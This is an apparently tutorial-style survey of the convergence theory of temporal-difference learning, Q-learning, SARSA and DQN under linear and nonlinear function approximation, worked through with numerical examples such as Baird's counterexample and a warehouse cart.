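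In *Fast Gradient-Descent Methods for Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Sutton, Maei and colleagues (2009) ran this example with a discount of 0.99 and every weight starting at 1 except $w_7$, which started at 10. The initial estimated value is therefore 3 in each outer state and 12 in the centre. The TD error is 0.99 × 12 − 3 = 8.88 in each outer state and −0.12 in the centre. Before multiplication by the step size, the six outer updates together add 53.28 to the shared weight $w_8$, and the central update subtracts 0.24. After one sweep through the states with a step size of 0.1, the outer values are about 11.9 and the central value is about 22.6, although all of them should be 0. The estimates grow without limit with further sweeps.

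Both examples combine function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which researchers call the deadly triad. In the two-cell corner, removing any one of the three restores convergence. With a table instead of function approximation, the estimate for cell 2 shrinks to 0 on its own and the estimate for cell 1 follows. Without bootstrapping, the target is the actual return, which is 0. With on-policy data, $A$ is 0.04. The triad can cause divergence but doesn't always, as the reset every 30 steps shows.

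The table lists the main remedies and the average change each one makes to the weight in the two-cell corner when $p$ is one half. A minus sign means the weight moves towards its correct value of 0.

| Method | What it removes or repairs | Average change in $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| TD | nothing | $+0.47\,\alpha w$ |
| Monte Carlo | replaces the bootstrapped target with the actual return | $-2.5\,\alpha w$ |
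| TD on-policy | replaces the data, so that $p$ is 0 | $-0.04\,\alpha w$ |
| Residual gradient | also differentiates the target | $-0.48\,\alpha w$ |
| GTD2 and TDC | follow the gradient of the error in the projected Bellman equation | $-0.088\,\alpha w$ |
| Emphatic TD | reweights the off-policy updates | $-3.49\,\alpha w$ |

The methods can't be ranked by these rates because their updates have very different amounts of noise, and emphatic TD multiplies its updates by factors that average 100 in this example. The target network in DQN is another attempt to fix the problem, and it has its own theory.

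### Monte Carlo returns

A Monte Carlo method waits for the return $G$ and uses it as the target. It minimises the average squared distance to the true values,

$$\sum_s d(s)\,\big(V^\pi(s) - w^\top x(s)\big)^2 ,$$

which is an ordinary regression problem. The matrix in its expected update is $C = \Phi^\top D\,\Phi$. This does not contain $P$ at all, and it is positive definite for any $D$ that covers the states, provided the features are not redundant. The estimates converge to $\Pi V^\pi$, the best approximation under the weights $d(s)$, so the factor of 7.1 disappears as well.

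The drawbacks of using full returns are noise and delay. If each reward varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, a full return at $\gamma = 0.99$ has a standard deviation of about 7.1, so estimating its mean to a given precision takes about 50 times as many samples as estimating the mean of a single reward. The agent also has to wait for the return, which is a problem in a task that never ends.

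Monte Carlo learning works with any choice of starting states, but the returns must come from the policy being evaluated. If a different policy $\mu$ chose the actions, the usual correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each outcome by the ratio $\rho = \pi(a \mid s)/\mu(a \mid s)$ for every action that led to it. For the cart that moves at random, the ratio is 2 for a move to the right and 0 for a move to the left. A sequence of ten moves therefore gets a weight of 1,024 about once in a thousand tries and a weight of 0 otherwise, so the estimate is correct on average but uses very little of the data.

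TD(λ) methods range between one-step TD and Monte Carlo, using a setting λ between 0 and 1 to blend one-step targets with longer ones. With on-policy data, the original bound of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy has the factor $(1-\lambda\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is 100 for λ = 0, 10.9 for λ = 0.9 and 1 for λ = 1, which is Monte Carlo. They note that experiments often show faster learning with λ below 1, so a user may reasonably accept a worse limit.

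### Residual gradients

TD is called a semi-gradient method because it differentiates the squared TD error only through the estimate and treats the target as a fixed number. Baird's residual-gradient method differentiates both, so it performs true gradient descent on the mean squared Bellman error, $\lVert \Phi w - T\Phi w\rVert_D^2$, the squared distance between the estimates and their Bellman update. According to *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it converges to a local minimum under mild conditions, even with off-policy data and neural networks. With linear features the objective is a convex quadratic, so every local minimum is a global one.

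The difficulty lies in estimating the gradient. Kang (2026) explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that one sampled next state gives an unbiased target, but squaring the error adds the target's variance to the loss. On the slippery floor from the previous section, the cart lands in a cell worth 5 with probability 0.8 and in a cell worth 0 otherwise, and the correct estimate is 3.6. The Bellman error at 3.6 is zero, but the average squared TD error is 3.24. An agent that minimises the squared TD error can reduce it by moving the values of the two landing cells closer together, even though 5 and 0 are correct. Avoiding this requires two independent next states from the same starting state, which a simulator can supply but a single pass through the world cannot.

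Sutton, Maei and colleagues use an example to show how large the distortion can be. State A leads to B or C with equal probability, B always ends with a reward of 1, C always ends with a reward of 0, and there is no discounting. TD finds the correct values of 1 for B and 0 for C, while the residual-gradient method with one sample finds 3/4 and 1/4. Using two samples of the next state fixes this, but not in a variant where A is really two states with identical features, one of which always leads to B and the other always to C. The second sample is then always identical to the first, and the Bellman error itself is smallest at 3/4 and 1/4. The method converges reliably, but to the minimum of an objective that can favor wrong values over correct ones. Sutton, Mahmood and White report that it also often learns slowly in practice.

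### Gradient TD

Gradient TD methods keep the TD fixed point as their goal and change the route to it. The first of them, GTD, came from Sutton, Maei and Szepesvári (2008), in *A Convergent O(n) Temporal-difference Algorithm for Off-policy Learning*. It minimises the squared length of the expected TD update, $\lVert b - Aw\rVert^2$, which is zero exactly at the fixed point. GTD2 and TDC, which followed in 2009, minimise the mean squared projected Bellman error:

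$$\lVert \Phi w - \Pi T\Phi w\rVert_D^2 = (b-Aw)^\top C^{-1}(b-Aw).$$

Half of its negative gradient is $A^\top C^{-1}(b - Aw)$. This is a product of several averages, so the agent cannot estimate it without bias from one transition. The solution is a second weight vector $h$, which learns to approximate $C^{-1}(b-Aw)$ by ordinary regression on the TD errors:

$$h \leftarrow h + \beta\,\big(\delta - h^\top x(s)\big)\,x(s).$$

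The two methods then use $h$ in slightly different ways:

$$\text{GTD2:}\quad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(x(s) - \gamma x(s')\big)\,\big(x(s)^\top h\big),$$

$$\text{TDC:}\quad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta\,x(s) - \alpha\gamma\,x(s')\,\big(x(s)^\top h\big).$$

TDC is the ordinary TD update plus a correction. If $h$ starts at zero and $\beta$ is small, its early updates are almost the same as TD's.

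Sutton, Maei and colleagues proved that both methods converge with probability 1 to the TD fixed point. Their proofs assume that $A$ and $C$ are invertible and that transitions are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, which may be unrelated to $P$. GTD2 requires a fixed ratio between its two step sizes, while TDC requires $\alpha/\beta$ to go to zero, so that $h$ adapts much faster than $w$. The proofs don't cover Baird's example, because its eight features for seven states make $C$ singular, but both methods still converged on it in the experiment.

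GTD, GTD2 and TDC have an extra step size to tune, need about twice the computation of TD, and sometimes learn more slowly. On four small on-policy problems, GTD was slowest, then GTD2, while TDC was about as fast as TD. The order was the same in learning to evaluate positions in 9×9 Go, with 63,303 weights, although the differences among GTD2, TDC and TD were probably within the noise. These results are weak evidence about speed on off-policy problems, where the methods are needed. There, the weights approach the solution at a rate that depends on $A^\top C^{-1}A$, which is roughly the square of $A$. In the two-cell corner, this quantity is 0.088 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.00003 when $p$ is 0.05, so with the same step size TDC would converge nearly 3,000 times more slowly at the smaller $p$.

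Least-squares TD (LSTD) avoids iteration by estimating $A$ and $b$ from the data and solving $Aw = b$. The memory it needs grows with the square of the number of weights, and in the Go problem $A$ would have had 4 billion entries.

### A fixed point that is far from the truth

Gradient TD and LSTD find the TD fixed point even where TD diverges, but the error bound for that point assumes on-policy data. Kolter (2011), in *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD*, showed that no such bound exists in general for off-policy data, even when the features can represent the true value function almost exactly.

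Kolter's example has two states with true values of 1 and 1.05 and a discount of 0.99. From either state, the next state is equally likely to be either one. The single feature is 1 in the first state and 1.051 in the second, so a weight of 1 gives an error of only 0.001. On-policy, each state supplies half of the data. Solving $Aw = b$ for other shares gives the following results:

| Share of data from the first state | $A$ | Weight at the fixed point | Estimated values |
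|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (on-policy) | 0.0112 | 0.998 | 0.998 and 1.049 |
| 0.70 | 0.0006 | 1.31 | 1.31 and 1.38 |
| 0.711 | 0.00002 | 10.5 | 10.5 and 11.0 |

Just above 0.711, $A$ passes through zero and the fixed point goes to infinity. $A$ is positive in all three rows, so ordinary TD also converges, and a user who checked only for convergence would find nothing wrong in the third row. Kolter concludes that convergence alone is not a sufficient standard for an off-policy method, and I think the example fully justifies this conclusion.

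Kolter's remedy is to reweight the data until a relaxed form of the on-policy contraction holds. This restores an error bound whose factor grows with the remaining mismatch between the data and the policy's long-run distribution. The method requires solving an optimisation problem over the whole sample, and Kolter left open how best to limit the weights in practice.

### Emphatic TD

Emphatic TD corrects the mismatch between $D$ and $P$ directly. In theory, importance sampling could remove the mismatch completely by multiplying each update by the product of all the ratios since the start of training, which would turn off-policy state frequencies into on-policy ones. In long tasks, the variance of that product is too high for the method to be useful.

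Sutton, Mahmood and White aim for a different set of weights that is easier to reach. They imagine that the agent switches to the target policy at every step and follows it until discounting makes the future negligible. The weight of a state, $f(s)$, is the discounted number of visits it would then receive:

$$f = d + \gamma P^\top d + (\gamma P^\top)^2 d + \dots$$

With $f$ in place of $d$, the column sums of the middle matrix equal $d(s)$. These sums are positive, so $A$ is positive definite for any behaviour that tries every action the policy might take. In the two-cell corner with $p = 1/2$, $f$ is 0.5 for cell 1 and 99.5 for cell 2, so cell 1 receives 0.5% of the total weight, far below the 3.9% at which divergence starts.

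The agent does not need to know $P$ to apply these weights. It keeps a single running number $F$, starting at 1, and multiplies each update by it:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\rho_{t-1}F_{t-1} + 1, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,F_t\,\rho_t\,\delta_t\,x(s_t).$$

The method has one weight vector and one step size, which makes it simpler to use than gradient TD. The 2015 paper proves that the expected update is stable and cites work by Yu for convergence with probability 1.

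This method adds variance, though less than the full correction does. For the cart that moves at random, each move to the right multiplies $F$ by 1.98 and adds 1, while each move to the left resets it to 1. After ten moves to the right in a row, which happens about once in a thousand times, $F$ is about 1,870, while its average is only 100. The expected square of $F$ grows by a factor of almost 2 at every step, so its variance grows without limit. The average update is stable, but a few enormous updates dominate that average, so a run of realistic length may behave very differently.

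### Nonlinear approximators

With a neural network, TD replaces $x(s)$ with the gradient of the estimate, and the on-policy theorem no longer applies. The matrix $A$ changes with the parameters. The representable value functions form a curved surface instead of a flat one, so a function may have more than one closest point on it, and projecting two functions onto it can increase the distance between them.

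Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed an example in which nonlinear TD diverges on-policy. It has three states, no rewards, and a policy that visits all three states equally often. The approximator has a single parameter $\theta$. As $\theta$ increases, the three estimated values trace a spiral that winds slowly outwards in a plane around the origin, where the correct values lie. The Bellman update gives TD a target that is always closer to the origin than the current values, but rotated in the direction the spiral winds. Changing $\theta$ can only move the values along the spiral, and moving forwards brings them closer to the target. So $\theta$ keeps increasing, and the estimates move further from zero with every turn.

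They analysed the average update in this example, not the full random process. They also described the approximator as somewhat contrived and left open whether neural networks could diverge in the same way. The example still rules out any theorem that on-policy TD converges for every smooth approximator.

Methods that follow a true gradient keep more of their convergence guarantees when the approximator is nonlinear. Monte Carlo and residual-gradient learning still descend a fixed objective, so under the usual conditions they approach a stationary point, but the objective may have many local minima. In 2009 Maei and colleagues extended GTD2 and TDC to smooth nonlinear approximators. They replaced the projection onto the curved surface of representable value functions with a projection onto its tangent plane at the current parameters. This adds a term to the gradient that involves second derivatives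 of the network, but the computation per step still grows linearly with the number of parameters. Both methods converge with probability 1 to stationary points of the new objective if an added step keeps the parameters inside a bounded region. The gradient methods converged on the spiral example, where TD diverged. The convergence guarantee also covers off-policy data, but it does not bound the error of the resulting value estimates.

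## Improving the policy while learning: linear Q-learning and SARSA

Linear TD converges on-policy because the policy is fixed and the data come from it. When an agent improves its policy while learning, the policy is no longer fixed. Whenever the agent's estimates change enough to alter its choices, its update targets and the data it collects change too. Researchers can now describe the resulting behavior fairly precisely for linear features, and some runs settle on a bad policy or never settle on one.

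The two standard methods are linear Q-learning and its on-policy counterpart, SARSA, whose name lists what each update uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. Its target contains the action $a'$ that the agent actually takes next:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a';w) - Q(s,a;w)\,\big]\,x(s,a).$$

### One linear update for each greedy policy

The highest-rated action in every state, taken together, make up the greedy policy $g$. Suppose the agent explores epsilon-greedily. As long as the weights move too little to change $g$, the agent's behaviour is fixed, and the expected update has the same linear form as in policy evaluation:

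$$b_g - A_g w, \qquad A_g = \Phi^\top D_g\,(I - \gamma P_g)\,\Phi, \qquad b_g = \Phi^\top D_g\,\bar r .$$

These are the matrices from policy evaluation, but with one row per state-action pair. $D_g$ contains each pair's share of updates when the agent follows $g$ with some exploration. In $P_g$, the next action is greedy for Q-learning and epsilon-greedy for SARSA. With $g$ fixed, SARSA is therefore ordinary on-policy TD, while Q-learning is slightly off-policy because its targets leave out the exploration in its data.

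When the weights cross into a region with a different greedy policy, the expected update uses a different $A_g$ and $b_g$. The change in $P_g$ alone would be harmless, because the old and new greedy actions have equal estimates at the border, so the targets agree and the expected update only has a kink. But $D_g$ jumps. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and four moves, a move's share of the cart's choices in a cell goes from 2.5% to 92.5% as soon as it becomes the highest-rated one, and the cart may then start visiting quite different cells.

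Tabular Q-learning also has these jumps. *Does DQN Learn?* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) shows that they are harmless there because, in every region, the average update reduces the largest error at a rate of at least $p(1-\gamma)$, where $p$ is the smallest share of the data that any state-action pair can receive. With features, generally no such quantity shrinks in every region.

### An equation with no solution, or with two

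If the weights settle inside a region, the expected update is zero at the point where they settle, so they solve the projected Bellman equation, now with a maximum in it. For a fixed policy and on-policy data, the equation always has exactly one solution. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) points out that with the maximum, it may have no solution or several. Both cases can occur in a single cell of the warehouse.

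Suppose the cart is stuck in a cell where its two moves, left and right, both leave it in place. Every step earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so both moves are worth 10. The single feature is 1 for left and 3 for right, which makes the estimates $w$ and $3w$. The cart picks both moves equally often, whatever its estimates are. The higher estimate is $3w$ when $w$ is positive and $w$ when it is negative, so before multiplication by the step size the average change in the weight is

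$$2 + 0.4\,w \ \text{ for } w \ge 0, \qquad 2 - 3.2\,w \ \text{ for } w < 0 .$$

Both expressions are positive everywhere in their range. The equation has no solution, and the weight grows forever from any starting point.

If every step instead gives a reward of −1, the constant 2 becomes −2, and the average change is zero at two weights, 5 and −0.625. At a weight of 5, the estimates are 5 and 15, although the cart never receives a positive reward. This solution is unstable because a weight slightly above 5 diverges and a weight slightly below 5 falls to −0.625. At −0.625, the estimates are about −0.6 and −1.9, while the correct value is −10.

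### Chattering

In 1999 Richard Sutton put a related puzzle first in a list of open theoretical questions about reinforcement learning. The weights of linear SARSA with epsilon-greedy exploration sometimes have no fixed point, yet they do not diverge. Instead, they "seem to 'chatter' in the neighborhood of a good policy" (quoted in Gopalan and Thoppe). Sutton asked for a mathematical description of this behaviour and some assurance about the quality of the policies.

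A 1996 example by Geoffrey Gordon shows how chattering can arise. In each episode, the agent first chooses an upper or a lower route, and the second step then gives a reward of 2 on the upper route or 1 on the lower. The approximator has one weight for each route and one shared weight for the second step, so it gives the second step the same value on both routes. Suppose the agent takes the route it rates higher 90% of the time. The shared estimate then moves towards 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 while the agent rates the upper route higher, and towards 1.1 while it rates the lower route higher.

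Both route estimates move toward the shared estimate, and the leading route's estimate moves faster because the agent takes that route more often. If the shared estimate is the lowest of the three, the leading route's estimate falls faster than the other's and drops below it. The other route then takes the lead and loses it in the same way.

Gopalan and Thoppe reanalysed this example and conjecture that the weights converge if the step sizes shrink. All three estimates would converge to the same value between 1.1 and 1.9, which can differ from run to run. The policy could still switch between the two routes forever. This can also happen with tied moves in a table, but here one route gives twice the reward of the other.

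### From restrictive conditions to boundedness

Gordon proved in 2000 that the weights of linear SARSA stay in a bounded region. Proofs that the weights converge needed much stronger conditions. In 2008, Melo and colleagues proved convergence for linear Q-learning with a fixed behaviour policy, but that policy had to be close to optimal already, which assumes most of what the algorithm is meant to find. Other results covered SARSA with a softmax policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\kappa Q(s,a)}$, but only for small $\kappa$. This excludes any policy that reacts strongly to changes in its estimates.

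Sean Meyn removed both restrictions in 2024 by aiming for a weaker conclusion. According to Liu and colleagues, Meyn proved that with probability 1 the weights of unmodified linear Q-learning eventually stay below a fixed bound. Their own theorem from 2025 adds a rate for the average over runs. With step sizes proportional to $1/(t+t_0)$, it has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert w_t\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{B_1}{(t+t_0)^{B_2}}\,\lVert w_0\rVert^2 + B_3 ,$$

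so the influence of the starting weights fades and a constant $B_3$ remains. That constant depends on the discount factor, the numbers of states and actions, and the largest reward and feature vector.

Both theorems require a particular way of exploring. With probability $\varepsilon$ the agent acts at random, and otherwise it follows a softmax policy whose $\kappa$ adapts to the weights:

$$\kappa = \frac{\kappa_0}{\lVert w\rVert} \ \text{ if } \lVert w\rVert \ge 1, \qquad \kappa = \kappa_0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

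When the weight vector is longer than 1, multiplying it by ten leaves every action probability unchanged. In the one-cell example with $\kappa_0 = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the cart moves right 93% of the time whether the weight is 1 or 100. The proof by Liu and colleagues depends on this rule because it keeps the expected update from changing too abruptly as the weights move. The proof also requires a small enough $\varepsilon$, a large enough $\kappa_0$ and $t_0$, and an environment in which random behaviour can reach every state from every other, with no fixed period to its visits.

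### Why this does not contradict Baird

Baird's weights grow without limit, and so does the weight in the one-cell example, yet the title of the 2025 paper states that linear Q-learning does not diverge. The results differ because Baird's agent updates all seven states equally often however large its weights become, whereas in the bounded version the weights influence the agent's actions. When $\varepsilon$ is small and $\kappa_0$ is large, most of those actions are the greedy ones used in the targets. The data are then nearly on-policy, and in that case the expected update shrinks large weights.

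The stuck cart shows the effect with ordinary epsilon-greedy exploration. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it takes the higher-rated move 95% of the time. For a reward of 1 and a positive weight, the average change becomes $2.9 - 0.77w$ instead of $2 + 0.4w$. For a negative weight, the average change is always positive, so the weight settles at about 3.8 from any starting value. If $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.69, however, the cart explores so much that the coefficient of $w$ becomes positive again and the weight grows forever. A softmax policy with a very small $\kappa_0$ has the same problem because it chooses almost at random.

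The theorems therefore don't cover an agent that learns from another cart's records, or from any other data that don't depend on its weights. They also don't establish how well the agent will act. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor leaves the greedy policy unchanged, so any ball around zero, however small, contains weights for every greedy policy that the features can express, including the worst.

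### How Gopalan and Thoppe describe the limits

A theory of what happens inside the bounded region must handle the jumps. The ODE method normally requires the expected update to change continuously with the weights, so Gopalan and Thoppe replaced the differential equation with a differential inclusion. This allows a set of directions at each point instead of just one.

They first divide the space of weights into greedy regions, one for each greedy policy the features can express. Each region is a cone with its tip at zero. In the one-cell example, the regions are the positive and the negative weights.

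Inside a region, the weights follow the linear flow $\dot w = b_g - A_g w$. If $A_g$ is stable, this flow converges to the point $A_g^{-1}b_g$, which Gopalan and Thoppe call the region's landmark. For SARSA, the landmark is the TD fixed point of the region's epsilon-greedy policy, so the agent is doing ordinary policy evaluation while it stays in the region. The weights may settle at the landmark if it lies in its own region. If it lies elsewhere, they may reach the border on the way and start following a different flow.

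The remaining step is to join the flows at the borders. Suppose a single weight moves down at speed 1 when it is positive and up at speed 1 otherwise. With shrinking steps it converges to 0, but no solution of the differential equation stays there, because the velocity at 0 is +1. The differential inclusion allows every velocity between −1 and +1 there, including zero, so the weight can stay at 0. In general, it allows any weighted average of the flows that meet at a border.

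Where both flows point towards the border, the weights cannot leave it. They cross back and forth in ever smaller steps and slide along the border until they reach a point where some average of the two flows is zero:

$$\lambda\,(b_1 - A_1 w) + (1-\lambda)\,(b_2 - A_2 w) = 0 .$$

This is a sliding-mode attractor, at which the weights converge but the greedy policy keeps alternating between two policies. In the long run, the agent makes a fraction $\lambda$ of its updates under the first policy.

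The main theorem shows that if the noisy algorithm's weights stay bounded, then with probability 1 they converge to a connected set in which the joined flows can keep them forever, such as a landmark or a sliding-mode attractor. The theorem assumes linearly independent features, the usual step-size conditions, and that every epsilon-greedy policy can reach all states without a fixed period. It also idealises the data by treating each state as an independent draw from the long-run distribution of a recent policy, rather than as the result of the agent's previous step.

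Boundedness is an assumption here. Gordon's result proves it for plain SARSA, but the theorems of Meyn and of Liu and colleagues do not prove it for epsilon-greedy Q-learning, because they require action probabilities that change continuously.

### Three runs from one starting point

Gopalan and Thoppe tested the theory on a problem with two states, two actions and two features. The first feature of each state-action pair is its optimal value, so the weights 1 and 0 represent $Q^*$ exactly. They trained a linear version of DQN three times from the same starting weights, for which the greedy policy was already optimal. One run converged to the optimal policy, another converged to a suboptimal one, and the third kept switching between two suboptimal policies.

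The table gives the true values of the four possible greedy policies and their landmarks, calculated from the rewards, transition probabilities and features in the paper. The discount factor is 0.9 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. "Policy 2, 1" means action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in state 2.

| Greedy policy | True value in state 1 | True value in state 2 | Landmark | Region that contains the landmark |
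|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 (optimal) | 2.58 | 1.91 | (1, 0) | its own |
| 2, 2 | 0.39 | −0.55 | (0.23, −0.59) | its own |
| 1, 1 | −1.34 | −1.52 | (−0.61, −0.14) | that of policy 1, 2 |
| 1, 2 (worst) | −2.38 | −2.76 | (−1.18, 0.69) | that of policy 1, 1 |

The first two landmarks are stable fixed points, so the projected Bellman equation has more than one solution even though the features are perfect. At the second, an agent can get stuck with a policy that could be improved. If it follows policy 2, 2 but tries action 1 once in state 2, its average return is −0.11, compared with −0.55 for action 2. With a table, the agent would eventually learn this and switch to action 1. At the landmark, however, the estimates are −0.56 for action 1 and 0.46 for action 2. Only about 1.7% of the updates are for action 1 in state 2, and the same two weights must also fit the other 98.3%.

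The last two landmarks lie in each other's regions, so the weights move into the region of policy 1, 2 under policy 1, 1 and move back under policy 1, 2. They end up at a sliding-mode attractor on the border, near (−1.07, 0.20), where the two actions in state 2 have equal estimates. This run therefore alternates between the two worst policies. Setting the weighted average of their flows to zero at the attractor shows that the run spends roughly nine-tenths of its time on policy 1, 2, the worst policy.

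Sutton's description of chattering near a good policy is therefore too optimistic in general. The optimal policy's region borders both traps, but the average update does not move the weights across the border.

More training would not help the two bad runs. According to the theorem, neither would a different replay length, target-network schedule or step-size schedule, because these settings do not change the list of possible limits, although they can affect which limit a run is likely to reach. The step size in the experiment was $2/n$ at update $n$, so the first updates were very large, and a few random transitions early on probably decided where each run ended. The exploration rate $\varepsilon$, however, appears in $A_g$ and $b_g$, so changing it can move the landmarks.

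### A problem where every run finds the worst policy

In the three-run example, a user who trained several times would notice that the results disagreed. Gopalan and Thoppe also constructed a problem where repeated runs agree on a bad policy. It too has two states, two actions and two features, with a discount factor of 0.75 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1. Linear DQN converges with probability 1 to a single point, and the greedy policy at that point is the worst of the four deterministic policies. That policy's true values are about −4.36 and −1.86 in the two states, compared with −0.34 and 0.72 for the best policy.

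This happens because all four landmarks lie in the region of the worst policy. Even an agent that starts with the best policy and gathers its data with it adjusts its weights toward that region. Once the weights are there, they stay, because the region contains the worst policy's own landmark.

The features in this problem cannot represent $Q^*$, but they can express the best policy, which the weights −1 and −10 select. These weights give estimates between about −10 and −12, far from the true values. The update moves away from those weights because it reduces errors in the values, regardless of how good the resulting choices are.

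### A sufficient condition for convergence

Lee and Lim worked out in May 2026 when linear Q-learning does converge to a single point. Their theory requires the data to come from a fixed distribution $D$ that covers every state-action pair. The expected update then has no jumps. For each deterministic policy $\pi$, define the matrix

$$M_\pi = I - \alpha\,\Phi^\top D\,(I - \gamma P_\pi)\,\Phi .$$

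If two agents with different weights apply the same expected update, the difference between their weights changes by a weighted average of these matrices. This holds because the difference between two maxima lies between the smallest and largest differences of the corresponding entries, so it equals the average of those differences under some mixture of actions. Q-learning therefore behaves like a system that switches between linear updates.

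What matters is how fast the difference could grow under the worst possible order of switching. The joint spectral radius measures this:

$$\rho = \lim_{k\to\infty}\ \max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k}\ \lVert M_{\pi_k}\cdots M_{\pi_1}\rVert^{1/k}.$$

If $\rho$ is below 1, the projected Bellman equation has exactly one solution and the expected update converges to it from any starting weights. With random samples and a small constant step size $\alpha$, the average distance to the solution shrinks to order $\sqrt{\alpha}$. This second result holds only if the samples are drawn independently, so it does not cover learning from consecutive steps of one trajectory.

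With a single weight, the matrices are numbers and $\rho$ is the largest of their absolute values. For the stuck cart with a step size of 0.1, picking both moves equally often gives 1.04 and 0.68, so the condition correctly fails. If the cart moves right 90% of the time regardless of its estimates, the numbers are 0.936 and 0.432, and the condition holds. For a reward of 1, the weight then converges to a unique limit of about 4.4, but this gives inaccurate estimates of 4.4 and 13.1 for two moves that are both worth 10.

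The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one of Lee and Lim's examples, each update multiplies a positive weight by 0.397 and a negative weight by −1.304, so $\rho$ is 1.304. But a negative weight becomes positive after one update and then shrinks toward zero, so the repeated multiplication by −1.304 that would cause divergence never occurs.

This condition is easy to check in such small cases but hard to check in realistic ones. There is one matrix per deterministic policy, so the cart with 100 cells and four moves has $4^{100}$ matrices, about $10^{60}$. John Tsitsiklis and Vincent Blondel showed in 1997 that the joint spectral radius of even two matrices is hard to compute or approximate. A user can sometimes avoid the calculation by finding one norm in which every matrix shrinks all vectors. Lee and Lim do this for a problem with three states and eight policies, where the largest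 matrix norm is 0.968.

A penalty on large weights can also bring $\rho$ below 1, but it changes the algorithm and usually its limit. In one example with a step size of 0.1, the weight grows by a factor of 1.62 per update, and a penalty of 20 changes that factor to −0.38. But a penalty of 40 would make the factor −2.38, and the weight would diverge again, changing sign at every update.

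## DQN and its target network: what has been proved

The deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the fixed features of linear Q-learning with a neural network and adds a replay buffer and a target network, both meant to keep training stable. A team at DeepMind introduced DQN in 2013 and by 2015 had used it to learn dozens of Atari games from screen pixels. Researchers have since proved convergence for several relatives of DQN, but each theorem changes or omits something that practitioners rely on.

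### The algorithm

DQN keeps two sets of network parameters, the set $\theta$ that it trains and an older copy $\theta^-$, the target network. It repeats these steps:

1. In state $s$, the agent chooses an action epsilon-greedily, using the estimates $Q(s,a;\theta)$.
2. It stores the transition $(s,a,r,s')$ in the replay buffer, which discards its oldest entry once it is full.
3. Every few steps it draws a random minibatch of transitions from the buffer and computes a target for each one, $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$.
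4. It takes one gradient step on $\theta$ to reduce the average of $(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2$.
5. At fixed intervals it copies $\theta$ into $\theta^-$.

A common variant, the soft update, replaces the occasional copy with a small move at every step, $\theta^- \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\theta^- + \tau\,\theta$.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* by van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) uses fairly typical settings for Atari. The buffer holds a million transitions, and the agent takes one gradient step on 32 of them after every four actions. It copies the network to the target network every 2,500 actions, or 625 gradient steps.

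The replay buffer deals with correlated data. Without it, a cart that spends an hour in one aisle would spend that hour fitting its network to that aisle, making its estimates worse for the rest of the warehouse. The buffer also makes the training data change more gradually when the greedy policy changes, since 10,000 new transitions replace only 1% of a full buffer. However, the data now come from a mixture of old policies, which makes learning more off-policy.

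The target network addresses bootstrapping by preventing an update from changing its own target until the weights are next copied. Epsilon-greedy exploration has the same purpose as in tabular Q-learning and does little for stability directly.

### Frozen targets and fitted Q-iteration

In the parcel example, the cart's estimate was 2 and its target 5.5, and repeated Q-learning updates on that one transition multiplied the gap by 2.03 each time. With the target frozen at 5.5, every update halves the gap, and the estimate converges to 5.5 as the weights move from 1 and 0.5 to 1.7 and 1.9. Once these weights are copied to the target network, the best move from the new cell has an estimated value of 16.9, and the new target is 16.2. The gap is now 10.7, about three times the gap at the start of the previous round, so the estimates diverge over successive rounds even though the regression within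 each round converges.

If the agent solved each regression completely before copying, it would be running fitted Q-iteration:

$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a') - f(s,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $f$ ranges over the functions that the network can represent. With a table this is value iteration, apart from sampling error.

Freezing the target also removes the need for two independent next states, a requirement that made residual gradients impractical. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out, the variance of the targets then no longer depends on the parameters being fitted. On the slippery floor, the landing cells keep their values during the fit, so the best estimate is the correct value, 3.6.

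Errors in the regressions accumulate in a simple way. Let $e_k$ be the largest error of $Q_k$ compared with $Q^*$, and let $\eta_k$ be the largest difference between $Q_{k+1}$ and the exact Bellman update of $Q_k$. The contraction property gives

$$e_{k+1} \le \gamma\, e_k + \eta_k .$$

If every regression is accurate to within $\eta$, the error therefore ends up at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. For the warehouse cart with a discount of 0.9, regressions accurate to 0.1 give final estimates accurate to 1. The earlier bound on policies then allows a loss of 20, even though no return can exceed 10. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the regressions would have to be accurate to 0.005 for every state and action. In the parcel example, the fit was perfect for the transition in the data but very poor in the cell that supplied the target.

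### Fan and colleagues: a perfect fit in every round

*A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) contains the first theorem to treat DQN with a neural network as fitted Q-iteration. The theorem replaces the replay buffer with a large batch of independent transitions in every round. The network uses rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Most of its weights must be zero, and none may exceed 1 in absolute value. The theorem also assumes finitely many actions and bounded rewards.

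Under these and some further conditions, the error of the resulting policy has two parts. The algorithmic part shrinks geometrically with the number of rounds. The statistical part remains, because the network can't represent every target exactly and the sample is finite. At a discount of 0.99, an algorithmic part that shrinks by 1% per round needs 459 rounds to fall to 1% of its initial size. With the Atari settings above, this would take about 1.1 million actions, well within an ordinary training run.

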